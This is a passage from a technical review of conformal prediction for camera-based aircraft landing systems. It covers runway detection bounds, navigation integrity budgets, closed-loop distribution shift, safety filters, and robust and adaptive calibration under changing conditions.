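1. Choose the confidence threshold below which the system ignores a detection. A lower threshold keeps more boxes, and the method lowers it until the software keeps too few boxes on only a small share of calibration images.
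2. Match every true object to the nearest remaining box, however poor the fit, and choose the margin from the resulting errors.

Both steps can use the same calibration images, because the method chooses the margin using a slightly different threshold from the one it applies to new images, and the proof accounts for the difference. If the loss is 1 when a box fails to contain its object and 0 otherwise, limiting the average loss to α limits the probability of that failure to α. The theorem requires the detector to propose at least one box in each image, even if the box has very low confidence.

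A low threshold also keeps more false boxes, and the guarantee doesn't limit their number. A landing system would still have to choose which box to crop.

### Work since the runway study

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) is a larger version of LARD, with about 110,000 synthetic images from five sources. It covers 260 airports, many with several runways, and reserves about half of the airports for testing.

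One YOLO detector trained on these images had an average precision of 96.7% at 50% overlap and 81.2% at 75% overlap. Averaged over thresholds from 50% to 95%, it scored 69.7%, whereas YOLOv5 in the conformal study scored 97.1% by the same measure on its validation images. The comparison is rough because the two sets of images differ, but it suggests that boxes at unfamiliar airports fit less tightly and would need larger margins. Bougacha and colleagues note that conformal guarantees could be added to their evaluation, but they report none.

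At airports with parallel runways, a larger margin may also bring part of the neighbouring runway into the crop, and the second network could then pick the wrong corners. Zouzou and colleagues could not test this because LARD labels only one runway per image.

When the aircraft is close to the ground, the runway's near corners can leave the camera's view, and no margin can then recover them. Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026), in *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, address this by training a network to find the runway's edges as well as its corners. An edge can still show direction and perspective when its endpoints are out of view. In their training images, taken on 230 real approaches to 95 airports, 85% of the corners were visible on average, compared with 94% of the lines.

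Their network finds the box, corners and lines in a single pass over the whole image, so a tight box can't crop out a corner before it is detected. In such a system, the useful error bounds would be those on the corners and lines. Klushyn and colleagues already estimate a calibrated error distribution for each corner, though without a conformal guarantee.

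## What happens to the bound when the prediction steers the aircraft?

The bounds on angles, boxes and corners describe errors in an image, but an autopilot needs a bound on how many metres the aircraft could be from its intended path. Once the autopilot steers by the camera's estimates, they affect which images the camera takes next, so the calibration data may no longer apply.

### From pixels to metres

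If the software's estimate of the direction to the runway is off by 0.1°, its estimate of the aircraft's sideways position is off by about 9.7 metres at 3 nautical miles and 1.6 metres at half a nautical mile, assuming another instrument supplies the exact heading. Software that has only the image must use perspective. When the aircraft is left of the centreline, the far end of the runway appears further left than the near end. The difference between the two directions is small, so an error of 0.1° in that difference causes a larger position error.

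The software can use the runway's apparent size to estimate how far away it is. Suppose the runway is 45 metres wide and each pixel covers 0.025°. From 3 nautical miles away, the near edge is about 19 pixels wide. If the software relies on that edge and gets its width wrong by one pixel, its distance estimate is off by about 300 metres. On a 3° descent path, a height calculated from that distance would be off by about 16 metres.

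| Distance to runway | Sideways error from 0.1°, heading known | Sideways error from 0.1°, heading unknown | Distance error from one pixel of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nautical miles | 9.7 m | 28 m | 300 m |
| 1 nautical mile | 3.2 m | 5.2 m | 33 m |
| 0.5 nautical miles | 1.6 m | 2.1 m | 8 m |

The effect on the pose also depends on how the corner errors combine. If both near corners are one pixel too far left, the runway's direction is off by 0.025° but its width is correct. One-pixel errors in opposite directions leave the direction correct but change the width by two pixels, which changes the distance estimate by about 10% at 3 nautical miles. Separate bounds on the corners allow both cases, so a pose bound derived from them has to cover the worst combination.

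The miss levels of the landing pipeline's stages add up too. Suppose the enlarged box contains the whole runway in 99% of images, and the corner errors stay within their bounds in 99% of the crops from such boxes. The union bound then guarantees both in only 98% of images. Engineers can instead treat the whole pipeline as one predictor and score the final pose error directly. This needs only one miss level, but it doesn't show which stage caused a large error.

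### Alert limits and protection levels

Civil aviation already has a framework for such errors, called navigation integrity. The alert limit is the largest position error an operation can tolerate, with separate limits for horizontal and vertical errors. The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds a limit without an alert reaching the crew within a set time. The aircraft can't measure its position error, so the navigation system calculates a protection level, an upper bound that the error should exceed no more often than the integrity risk allows. If the protection level is larger than the alert limit, the system raises an alert.

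Thys and colleagues derive the allowed risk from an accepted probability of losing the aircraft, 10⁻⁸ per approach. They assume ten incidents for every accident, which gives an incident probability of 10⁻⁷, and allot half of that to wrong guidance without an alert. They then multiply by seven to account for the crew's help, which gives 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, and allot 2 × 10⁻⁷ of this to the on-board monitor.

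A conformal bound on position error resembles a protection level, but it lacks several things:

- **A response to the current measurements.** Suppose the sideways alert limit is 40 metres. The 0.62° bound from the 19-approach example exceeds 40 metres beyond 2 nautical miles and is smaller closer in. A system that compared the two would raise an alert on every approach beyond that distance and on none closer in, however good or bad the image. An interval that scales with the network's estimated error would avoid this.
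- **An explicit treatment of faults.** Thys and colleagues consider the risk without a fault and the risk when the software picks a landmark on the wrong runway or matches it to the wrong coordinates. Conformal calibration includes such faults only as often as they occur in the calibration data.
- **A very small miss level.** The conformal studies described so far use levels between 0.01% and 30%.
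- **A time limit for the alert.** Coverage is a property of the interval, and a separate rule has to turn it into an alert.

In return, conformal prediction needs no model of the errors. Protection levels usually rely on such a model, and Thys and colleagues acknowledge that cameras lack the decades of operational experience behind satellite navigation.

The lack of experience makes their budget for vision faults uncertain. They allot 4 × 10⁻⁸ to the fault-free case, which leaves 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ for faults. The article prints 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, but then the parts would not add up to the total. They also assume that a fault occurs on 1.6 approaches in 10,000. The monitor may therefore miss one fault in 1,000 if the larger figure is intended, or one in 10,000 if the printed figure is.

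### Checking the corners against the runway's shape

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a monitor of this kind from satellite navigation. In receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a receiver uses more satellites than it needs to calculate its position and checks whether their signals agree. The four corners of a runway likewise provide eight image coordinates, two more than the six unknowns in a pose.

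Their network predicts a position for each corner, along with a standard deviation for each coordinate. Training penalizes it for large errors relative to the predicted standard deviation, and for standard deviations that are larger than necessary. The check then works like this:

1. Find the pose that best fits the four corners, giving less weight to the uncertain ones.
2. Use this pose and the runway's known dimensions to calculate where the corners should appear in the image.
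3. Divide each remaining discrepancy by its predicted standard deviation, then square and add up the results.
4. Reject the estimate if the sum is too large.

If the predicted uncertainties are right, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. A limit of 9.2 would then reject 1% of good estimates.

Valentin and colleagues used 10,093 LARD images for training and 1,261 for validation. Their three networks had average errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels for the same networks with a standard output layer. The three networks ran at 30 to 60 images per second on a consumer laptop. All crops contained the whole runway, so these figures don't cover cases where the detector cuts off a corner.

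To test the monitor, they moved the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true position, imitating a mistake the network had made. Their plot shows the sums for these cases clearly separated from the normal ones, but the paper reports no detection rate. The same mistake could be harder to detect from further away. With the camera in the example above, moving the far end of a 3 km runway 184 metres closer shifts its corners by only about 1.7 pixels at 3 nautical miles, and the typical predicted standard deviation was about one pixel.

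The check also can't detect errors that look like a different pose. If a misaligned camera shifts all four corners by the same amount, a slightly different heading fits them almost perfectly. More generally, the four corners give eight coordinates and the pose has six unknowns, so most combinations of small errors change the estimated pose and leave little discrepancy. Valentin and colleagues warn that the method gets worse as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it can't detect a fault at all if they are perfectly correlated.

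The predicted uncertainties are calibrated, meaning that they roughly match the errors on the validation images, but they are not conformal, so no theorem guarantees coverage on a new image. The predicted standard deviations were slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use. Conformal calibration could instead set the size of this increase from one scaled score per approach.

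### Adding inertial and satellite data

Other sensors can supply some of the information the image lacks. *Accuracy bounds of inertial-vision aircraft guidance during a precision approach* (2025) describes a system that combines a runway camera with a satellite receiver, a barometric altimeter and an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. The inertial unit's angle drifts by about 0.01° per hour, or 0.0004° over a 150-second approach, so it can help distinguish a change of heading from a sideways movement.

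The system consistently met the accuracy requirement for a Category I approach when satellite signals lasted until the final segment. After long outages, the camera reduced the drift, but not always enough to meet the requirement. The study's accuracy figures are 95% bounds, which are much less strict than the integrity budget.

Thys and colleagues explain why adding a camera can make integrity harder to achieve. If one filter combines satellite and camera data, a fault in either can corrupt the result, and both must share one risk budget. Thys and colleagues propose two separate calculations that both use the inertial unit and altimeter. One adds satellite data and the other adds camera data. The system switches to the camera calculation only when satellite service is declared lost. This relaxes the limit on losing the satellite signal from 8 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ per approach, without adding vision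 faults to the satellite calculation.

A filter that combines measurements over time needs its own error bound. Averaging 25 images reduces independent errors to a fifth but doesn't reduce an error that all 25 share, such as one from a misaligned camera.

### How steering changes the errors

A simple autopilot shows how these errors reach the flight path. Suppose that once a second it removes 10% of the sideways offset that the camera reports. If the true offset is x and the camera's error is e, the next offset is

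x − 0.1(x + e) = 0.9x − 0.1e.

A constant error of 9.7 metres gradually moves the aircraft 9.7 metres to the opposite side of the centreline. Errors that are independent from one second to the next largely cancel, so the standard deviation of the resulting offset is only 23% of that of the errors. If every error is at most E, they can't push this simplified aircraft more than E off its path, but a real aircraft has inertia and can overshoot.

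The limit E must hold for the images the camera takes when the prediction steers the aircraft. If the calibration images come from approaches that pilots flew, most will show the runway from near the centreline. A camera-guided aircraft may drift to one side, where the network is less accurate, and the larger errors may push it further out. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, call this closed-loop distribution shift. This shift can occur even if the weather and airport match the calibration data.

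Including more positions in the calibration set isn't enough by itself. Dario and colleagues consider approaches up to 4° to either side, or about 390 metres at 3 nautical miles. As with the quadcopter's starting states, coverage could be much lower near one edge of that range than it is on average.

### Calibrating complete runs

The most direct solution is to calibrate the final system as a whole. Engineers freeze the network, the controller and all their settings, then let the system fly complete approaches. Each approach gets one score, such as its largest distance from the intended path. The usual guarantee then applies to the flight path of a new approach under the same conditions. The hovering quadcopter's flowpipes in the section on trajectories already used simulated flights controlled by the neural network.

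Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, tested calibration on complete runs with a simulated car that has to climb a hill. One network estimates the car's position from images and another controls its thrust. Their training images varied in contrast. They then did 4,000 runs in which the images were also blurred, and used half to set error bounds and half to test them. All errors stayed within the bounds in 94.7% to 96.1% of test runs, depending on how they divided the track into regions. The target was 95%. The bounds held despite the blur because the calibration runs were blurred too.

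The drawback is that any change to the system can alter the images it receives, so even retuning the autopilot would require a new set of landing approaches.

### Verifying the controller against the worst case

Geng and colleagues check the coverage of perception bounds and also feed the bounds into software that calculates every state the system could reach, even with the most harmful errors the bounds allow. The perception bounds are statistical, but the rest of the result follows from equations for the vehicle and its controller, provided that these equations are correct.

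Their main test used a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner. The car estimates its position from laser distance measurements and always steers fully left or fully right. The largest errors occurred near the corner, so a single bound for the whole track would have been unnecessarily wide elsewhere. They divided the track into up to nine rectangles and scored each run by its largest error in each rectangle. A union bound over the rectangles kept the total miss level at 5%.

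With five or more rectangles, the software verified at least a 95% probability that the car stays more than 20 cm from the walls. The best result was 21.1 cm. The single-score method of Cleaveland and colleagues, with bounds that varied with time instead of position, gave 20.0 cm at best. Most of these calculations took around 200 hours. The car can steer left or right at each step, so the number of possible paths grows quickly, and the software has to merge similar ones. When Geng and colleagues allowed it to track only 25 groups of paths, the verified distance fell to 9 cm.

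Calibrating directly on the car's distance from the wall would avoid this calculation and could use the same runs. But the calculation shows which errors the controller can tolerate, and it covers every starting position in the chosen area as long as the errors stay within the bounds. The error bounds still come from runs with one controller, so a different controller would need new calibration runs.

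Dixit and colleagues removed this dependence by scoring each environment by its worst error. They wanted a four-legged robot to avoid chairs. In each calibration room, they placed the sensor at a fixed set of sampled positions. The room's score was how much they had to enlarge the detected boxes to contain all the chairs from every position. The resulting bound holds for any path through the sampled positions, whichever controller chooses it, as long as the chairs don't move.

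At a 15% miss level, the method enlarged the boxes by 0.73 metres, while a method that averaged over positions enlarged them by only 0.02 metres. In 30 arrangements of chairs in a real room, the robot was safe in 90% of trials with the larger margin but hit a chair in half of them with the smaller one. Its paths were similar in length despite the larger margin, because it counted as occupied only the space that every successive box covered.

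A landing system could use the same approach by scoring each airport on its largest error over a grid of positions and orientations. Each airport would provide only one score, so a 1% miss level would need at least 99 airports. A single difficult viewing position could determine an airport's score, so the bound might be too wide to use.

### Building the bound into a safety filter

A safety filter sits between a learned controller and the vehicle. It passes on the controller's command if the command looks safe even after allowing for a margin of error, which conformal prediction can supply. Otherwise it substitutes a safer command, usually the closest one available.

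*Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) presents a safety filter for robots moving among other agents. One network predicts where the other agents will go, and conformal bounds surround the predictions. A second network is trained to follow the original controller's path while staying outside the bounds. In simulation, the filter reduced collisions by 80% with one learned controller and timed-out runs by 67% with a more cautious controller.

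The safety guarantee depends on the second network avoiding the bounds, which it may not always do because it learns this through penalties in training. The guarantee also depends on Strawn and colleagues' assumption that the robot's actions don't change how the others move. Calibration doesn't test either condition. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) addresses cases where the robot's actions do affect the others. If a robot keeps a larger distance, the people and vehicles around it react, and the calibration data no longer describe their behaviour.

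A filter can invalidate its own margin even when no other agents are present. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single variable x, which must not fall below zero. In the engineer's model, x changes at the rate u, where u is the command. In reality it changes at −(1 + x)u, so a positive command lowers x instead of raising it.

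During calibration, the controller always commands u = −0.3. The real x then rises, and every run is safe. The model's error is (2 + x) times the size of the command, and its 90% bound over a run of two time units is r = 1.34. The filter uses a control barrier function, a rule that limits how fast the system may approach the boundary. With a margin for model error, the rule here is

u + 0.5x ≥ r, or u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x.

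For starting values between 0 and 1, this requires a command of at least 0.84. The model predicts that x will rise, but the real x falls below zero within 0.7 time units in every run. The filter therefore makes every run unsafe, although the system was always safe without it. The larger commands also increase the model's error to about 2.7, twice the bound.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid this by changing the margin in steps and recalibrating with the controller currently in use. If r is the current margin and q is the new conformal bound, they choose the smallest next margin r′ that satisfies

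r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

The constant κ limits how much the model error can grow for each unit of change in the margin. With a current margin of r = 1.0, an error bound of q = 0.7 and κ = 0.2, the next margin is 0.75, because changing the margin by 0.25 could add 0.05 to the error bound. The method has an explicit formula for the next margin when κ is below 1, and the margin is guaranteed to converge, apart from sampling error, when κ is below one third. In the one-variable example, κ is at least 2, so neither result applies.

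*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) also limits how fast errors can change, but the limit applies from one location to another. It calibrates each region separately and widens the bound according to the region's size, because the controller may visit different parts of the region.

In *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the margin during operation, which they demonstrate on a simulated cart with a pole and a simulated quadcopter. The adaptive rule controls only the long-run miss rate, so their safety theorem has the same gap as the guarantee Muthali and colleagues state for vehicle forecasts.

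Finding κ could be difficult for an aircraft. The constant depends on how quickly two nearby flight paths can separate, and its theoretical value grows exponentially with the length of the run. If the gap could grow at a continuous rate of 10% per second, the growth factor over a 150-second approach would be e¹⁵, or about three million. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating this sensitivity from calibration runs instead, but this lowers the confidence in the final guarantee.

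## What if the flight differs from the calibration data?

A flight can differ from the calibration flights because the autopilot's steering changes what the camera sees. It can also differ because the aircraft flies to a new airport or into fog. The calibration images may come from a simulator, or they may show the same few runways thousands of times. Even without these differences, a bound that holds on 95% of all landings can fail on half of the landings at one airport.

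### Many images of a few runways

LARD's training set has 14,433 images but only 32 runways, or about 451 images per runway. Ducoffe and colleagues kept the number in the hundreds because thousands of images per runway would be too similar. When Dario and colleagues divided their LARD images, they kept each runway's images together, with 22 runways for training and five for validation, because a random split would have put nearly identical views in both sets.

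For a claim about a new runway, the five validation runways count as only five calibration cases, so the bound is finite only for miss levels of at least 1/6, or about 17%. This limit applies even though the runways supply 1,458 images, which would seem enough for a miss level below 0.1%.

LARD's synthetic test images show 79 runways at 40 airports, with about 28 images per runway. If Zouzou and colleagues split the test set at random to calibrate and check their runway boxes, nearly every runway appeared in both parts, so their coverage rates apply to new images of runways already used for calibration. If each runway counted as one case, their rule for the box's four sides would need all 79 runways for calibration at a 5% miss level, leaving none for testing.

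Engineers can measure the size of the calibration set in flights if the claim is about another flight to the same airports, but they have to count airports if it is about a new airport.

*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) gives a less demanding alternative to scoring each airport by its largest error. Its method, hierarchical conformal prediction, gives each airport the same total weight, however many images it has, and bounds the error on a single image from a new airport. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that this method is conservative when there are few groups, because it raises the quantile by (1−α)/K for K calibration groups. With 40 airports and a 95% target, hierarchical conformal prediction uses the 97.4% quantile. With 19 airports it uses the largest error, and with 18 it gives no finite bound. The 2026 paper covers the case where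 a few observations from the new group are already available, such as the first landings at a new destination.

### New airports and bad weather

Counting by airport works only if the new airport resembles a random draw from the same population as the calibration airports. For LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues started with the world's 300 busiest airports and removed those with poor satellite imagery, so a small regional airport isn't a draw from that population.

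They also kept to good weather, partly because some of their image sources can't simulate anything else. Dario and colleagues tested the effect of other conditions by altering their test images. Their detector made at least one error on 20.2% of the original images, 24.2% with light fog, 29.3% with heavy fog, 61.6% with strong blur and 81.6% with strong random noise. These are detection errors, not failures of a conformal bound, but a bound calibrated on clear images makes no allowance for errors caused by fog, blur or noise.

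Performance can also change just outside the stated operating conditions, or operational design domain. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on runways viewed from inside their intended approach cones. It found 4,632 of 8,178 runways viewed from slightly outside their cones. A second detector, also trained on such views, found 7,808.

### Simulated and real images

Simulated approaches are easy to produce, and the simulator supplies the true position of the runway. But LARD's 103 real images, which Ducoffe and colleagues labelled by hand, differ from the synthetic ones in ways unrelated to the scenery. For example, the runway tends to be closer to the bottom right in the real images, probably because of where the camera sits in the cockpit.

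Even simulators differ from one another. Bougacha and colleagues trained detectors on different combinations of five image sources. A detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four sources. Training on all five gave the best average result.

The labels can differ too, because the same coordinates can correspond to slightly different places in two simulators. An offset of a few metres at a runway corner makes a label unusable, so Bougacha and colleagues measured the runway corners separately for each source. Otherwise, part of each calibration error would have come from the label.

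A bound calibrated on simulated images is guaranteed only for simulated images. Calibrating on LARD's real images would avoid this, but they come from only 36 airports. At a 5% miss level, the bound for a new airport would therefore equal the largest of 36 errors, one from each airport.

### A failing airport behind a good average

Suppose an airline makes 1,000 landings, 20 of them at a small airport with faded runway markings.

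| | Landings | Bound holds | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other airports | 980 | 940 | 95.9% |
| Small airport | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

This is consistent with a marginal guarantee of 95%, even if the calibration flights are a perfect random sample of the airline's flights. A test on 100 random landings would probably miss the problem, since only about two would be at the small airport. If the airline later sent a tenth of its flights there, overall coverage would fall to 91.3%.

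Conditional coverage would rule this out, but no useful method can guarantee it without further assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates the known result that if a method guarantees coverage at every value of a continuous input, its intervals must have infinite average length at almost every value. This is because a calibration set almost never contains the exact input of the new case. Unless we assume that errors change smoothly, they could be enormous at that input and small everywhere around it.

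Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker goal, 1−α coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases. A simple way to reach it is to lower the overall miss level to α × δ. Protecting every group as large as the small airport's 2% requires a miss level of 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%. Even if all the misses fell on one such group, they would affect only 5% of it. The drawback is that every flight then needs a 99.9% bound, which requires at least 999 calibration flights. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better.

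Group-wise calibration is easier to achieve because it guarantees coverage only for groups that the user names in advance. The small airport needs 19 calibration flights of its own, which would take about 950 flights in total to collect at current traffic. The other airports keep their narrower bounds. If that takes too long, the airline could pool similar small airports, but the guarantee would then hold only on average over the pool. Barber and colleagues show that coverage is also possible for restricted families of groups, such as groups of nearby cases, though it becomes harder to achieve as the family becomes more complex.

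### Weighting for a known change

If the mix of conditions changes in a known way, we can reweight the calibration errors to match. Suppose 20 of 100 calibration approaches were in fog, but an airline expects fog on 40% of its approaches. Each foggy approach gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each clear one gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The next approach also needs a weight, because its error is unknown and could be larger than all the others.

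If the next approach is in fog, the total weight is 102, and the calibration errors within the bound must account for 95% of that, or 96.9. Calibration errors with a combined weight of up to 3.1 can therefore exceed the bound. If the largest errors all occurred in fog, only one of them can exceed it, so the bound is the second-largest error. Without weights, the bound would be the fifth-largest error.

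Weighting restores the 95% average for the new mix, but it has several limits:

- **The weights must be right.** Airlines may know how often they fly in fog, but not how often they will meet an unusual combination of glare, rain and worn markings.
- **The relation between conditions and errors must stay the same.** If next winter's fog is thicker than the fog in the calibration set, the weights don't correct for it.
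- **The condition must appear often enough.** Had only one of the 100 calibration approaches been in fog, the bound for a new foggy approach would be infinite.
- **Unequal weights waste data.** In the example, the 100 approaches are worth about 80 equally weighted ones.

Weighting the calibration data could help correct for differences in the aircraft's position. LARD 2.0 draws positions uniformly from each part of its approach cone, whereas real aircraft mostly stay near the standard path. An airline could calculate suitable weights from its recorded flights.

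### A bound for any shift up to a chosen size

Robust conformal prediction requires specifying only how much conditions will change, not how. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) develops it for several measures of the difference between two distributions. The easiest to explain is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

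Suppose the total variation between the calibration errors and the errors in use is at most ε. "The error exceeds q" is one such event, so

P(error > q in use) ≤ P(error > q in calibration) + ε.

To keep the left side at or below α, the calibration miss level must be α − ε. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.04, that level is 0.01, so the method uses the 99% quantile instead of the 95% quantile. After adjusting for n calibration cases, the quantile is (1 + 1/n)(1 − α + ε), which is 99.1% for n = 1,000.

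| Largest shift allowed for (ε) | Quantile for 95% coverage, with plentiful data | Minimum calibration cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 19 |
| 0.02 | 97% | 33 |
| 0.04 | 99% | 99 |
| 0.049 | 99.9% | 999 |
| 0.05 or more | no finite bound | none is enough |

A shift of 0.04 widens the bound by about 31% if errors are normally distributed and about 54% if they follow a double exponential distribution. At 0.05 the bound becomes infinite because the shift could give 5% of flights arbitrarily large errors, which would account for the entire miss level.

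For example, suppose 4% of flights go to a new airport where the network's error always exceeds the bound, and the rest are unchanged. With the 99% quantile, the bound fails on 1% of the other 96% of flights and on all of the 4%, for a total of 4.96%. The 95% guarantee holds even though coverage at the new airport is zero, because robust prediction guarantees coverage only on average over all flights.

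### Tests on an F-16, a robot arm and a quadcopter

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) extends the F-16 monitor of Lindemann, Qin and colleagues in this way. Its running example is simpler than the original study and adds independent noise at each time step to the altitude along one simulated F-16 flight. The noise has a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 feet in use. The aircraft must stay at or above 60 feet. After 100 steps, a network predicts the next five.

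The experiment used 2,000 calibration flights, a coverage target of 80% and an allowance of 0.142 for the shift, so the robust method used roughly the 94% quantile. It was repeated 50 times with 100 test flights each. The original study's direct method reached 80% coverage only with the robust correction. The more cautious indirect method reached it even without the correction.

The allowance of 0.142 is for the shift in the scores. The shift in the complete altitude paths is about 0.74, because small differences in noise add up over more than 100 steps. With a 20% miss level, an allowance of 0.74 would leave no finite bound. The theorem requires only the score shift, which can never be larger than the path shift, but someone has to measure prediction errors in the new conditions to use it.

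In the second experiment, a simulated robot arm picks up a 3 cm box, carries it past a human inspector and puts it down. The arm must slow down near the inspector. In calibration, each of the box's two starting coordinates varied over a 20 cm range, and in use both ranges shifted by 1 cm. Zhao and colleagues used 1,500 calibration runs and 200 test runs, and again targeted 80% coverage. The indirect versions exceeded the target. For the direct version, the paper shows a histogram of coverage but no average. All of these figures exclude runs in which the arm failed to place the box.

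The estimated shift in the scores from moving the box by one centimetre is 0.051 for the direct method and 0.076 for the indirect ones. Both are above 0.05, which would rule out a finite bound at the 95% level.

Hashemi and colleagues report exact coverage rates for robust bounds on the surrogate model's error. For their hovering quadcopter, they multiplied the noise variance by 1.8 and then by 2.2. They also tested an unstable two-variable oscillator.

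| Test | Target | Shift allowed for | Estimated shift | Coverage, ordinary | Coverage, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, noise × 1.8 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.1445 | 70.86% | 88.58% |
| Quadcopter, noise × 2.2 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.2395 | 49.64% | 80.50% |
| Oscillator | 77% | 0.225 | 0.2085 | 55.73% | 95.87% |

The ordinary bound fell short of its target coverage every time, while the robust bound exceeded it, by nearly 19 percentage points for the oscillator. Robust bounds are designed for the most harmful shift of a given size, and real shifts are usually less harmful. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) reduces this excess coverage by treating a change in the inputs separately from a change in how inputs relate to outcomes.

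### Bounds that adjust during operation

Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about the shift and corrects the bound as errors come in. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, give the standard rule. Let a be the miss level currently in use, α the target and γ a step size. After each prediction,

new a = a + γ(α − e),

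where e is 1 if the bound missed and 0 if it held. Muthali and colleagues use the same kind of rule for their vehicle forecasts. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers a by 0.95 percentage points, which widens the next bound, and a hit raises it by 0.05. In the long run the miss rate converges to α for any sequence of errors, even one chosen to cause trouble.

That guarantees little about the next landing. If *a* starts at 5%, the bound can miss six times in a row before *a* falls below zero. The bound then becomes infinite, and it takes 15 hits to make it finite again. With one estimate per second at 70 metres per second, the aircraft would fly 420 metres with wrong bounds, then about a kilometre with infinite ones, which are useless. Over a 150-second approach, the rule allows up to 13 misses, or 8.7% of the estimates.

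The rule also needs the aircraft's true position after each prediction. During a landing, that would require a second position source more accurate than the camera, which the crew could then use directly. The airline could instead update the bound once per flight, using precise position data that it processes after landing. The rule would then allow up to ten misses in the first 100 landings, and all ten could occur at the same foggy airport.

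Wu and colleagues also object that the standard rule reacts the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe. Their version lowers a by an extra amount when the miss coincides with a violation of a safety limit, in proportion to the violation's severity. In a simulation of a car climbing a hill, with a 10% target, this reduced the share of time steps with a violation from 5.98% to 1.53%. They prove a limit on the long-run frequency and average severity of violations, but not on the severity of any single one. The proof assumes that the controller can always find a command that satisfies the widened safety margin.

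### Monitors that reject unfamiliar images

A landing system can also refuse to give an estimate when an image looks unfamiliar. The three monitors that Dario and colleagues added to their runway detector do this in different ways:

- **An operating-conditions monitor** uses other sensors to check whether the aircraft's position and orientation are inside the approach cone.
- **An image monitor** measures brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges. It rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
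- **A model monitor** looks at values inside the detector, just before its output. It stores the ranges of these values for correct detections on the training images, and rejects a detection that falls outside them.

The table shows results on 2,212 unaltered test images. The first two columns of figures are shares of all images. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Monitor | Undetected error | Correct result rejected | Share of accepted images with an error |
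|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors roughly halve undetected errors, but mostly because they reject 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have reduced undetected errors to 12.0%. The accepted images are only slightly more reliable than before, and of the individual monitors, only the model monitor is clearly better than random rejection.

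The image monitor is intended for unusual conditions, but its results on altered images were mixed. In heavy fog, it reduced undetected errors from 29.3% to 1.2% of images by rejecting about 95% of all images. Rejecting so many may be the right response, since losing guidance is much less dangerous than getting wrong guidance. The monitor handled "frosted" blur badly. At medium strength, this blur caused errors on 38.6% of images, but the monitor accepted 81% of the images, and 41% of the accepted images had an error. The model monitor caught few of the errors on altered images.

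Engineers can combine a monitor with a conformal bound if they fix the monitor's settings first and then calibrate only on the images it accepts. The guarantee then applies to accepted images, but it still requires the images accepted in flight to resemble those accepted during calibration. The blurred images show that a monitor can't ensure this.

### Who can know the size of the shift?

Cauchois and colleagues consider estimating the expected shift essential to their method. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that its size is usually unknown beforehand, and they estimated it from 300,000 simulated trajectories under the new conditions. Zhao and colleagues used 800 runs from each setting for the robot arm. Both teams could do this because they had created the shift themselves. Zhao and colleagues suggest that in practice the allowance could be a tuning parameter, but an allowance chosen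 without estimating the shift doesn't guarantee coverage.

The relevant shift is in the network's errors, and measuring it takes labelled flights in the new conditions. Comparing the images themselves helps little. LARD's synthetic images, for example, carry a watermark unless users crop it out, so a simple program could tell them from real ones almost perfectly. The measured shift between the images would then be close to 1, even if the network's errors were the same on both.

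With enough such flights, however, robust prediction is unnecessary, because the predictor can be calibrated on them directly. Direct calibration takes only 19 flights at the 5% level. Estimating the miss rate at a single threshold to within one percentage point takes about 1,800, and total variation is at least as hard to estimate.

If every error grew by 0.01°, total variation could be large even though the bound would need to grow by only 0.01°. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a study of safe planning, describes an alternative, the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which allows all errors to change slightly and a small share of them to change by any amount. The user then has to justify both the size of the slight change and the share, whereas total variation requires only one number.

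An operator can know or control the size of some shifts. For example, an airline could limit flights to uncalibrated airports to 4% of the total, and an allowance of 0.04 would then cover whatever happened there, as long as nothing else changed. Engineers can also leave out one calibration airport at a time and measure how much its errors differ from those at the others. This gives a reasonable allowance for a new airport of the same kind, but not for new conditions such as snow.

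## How rare a failure can calibration data rule out?

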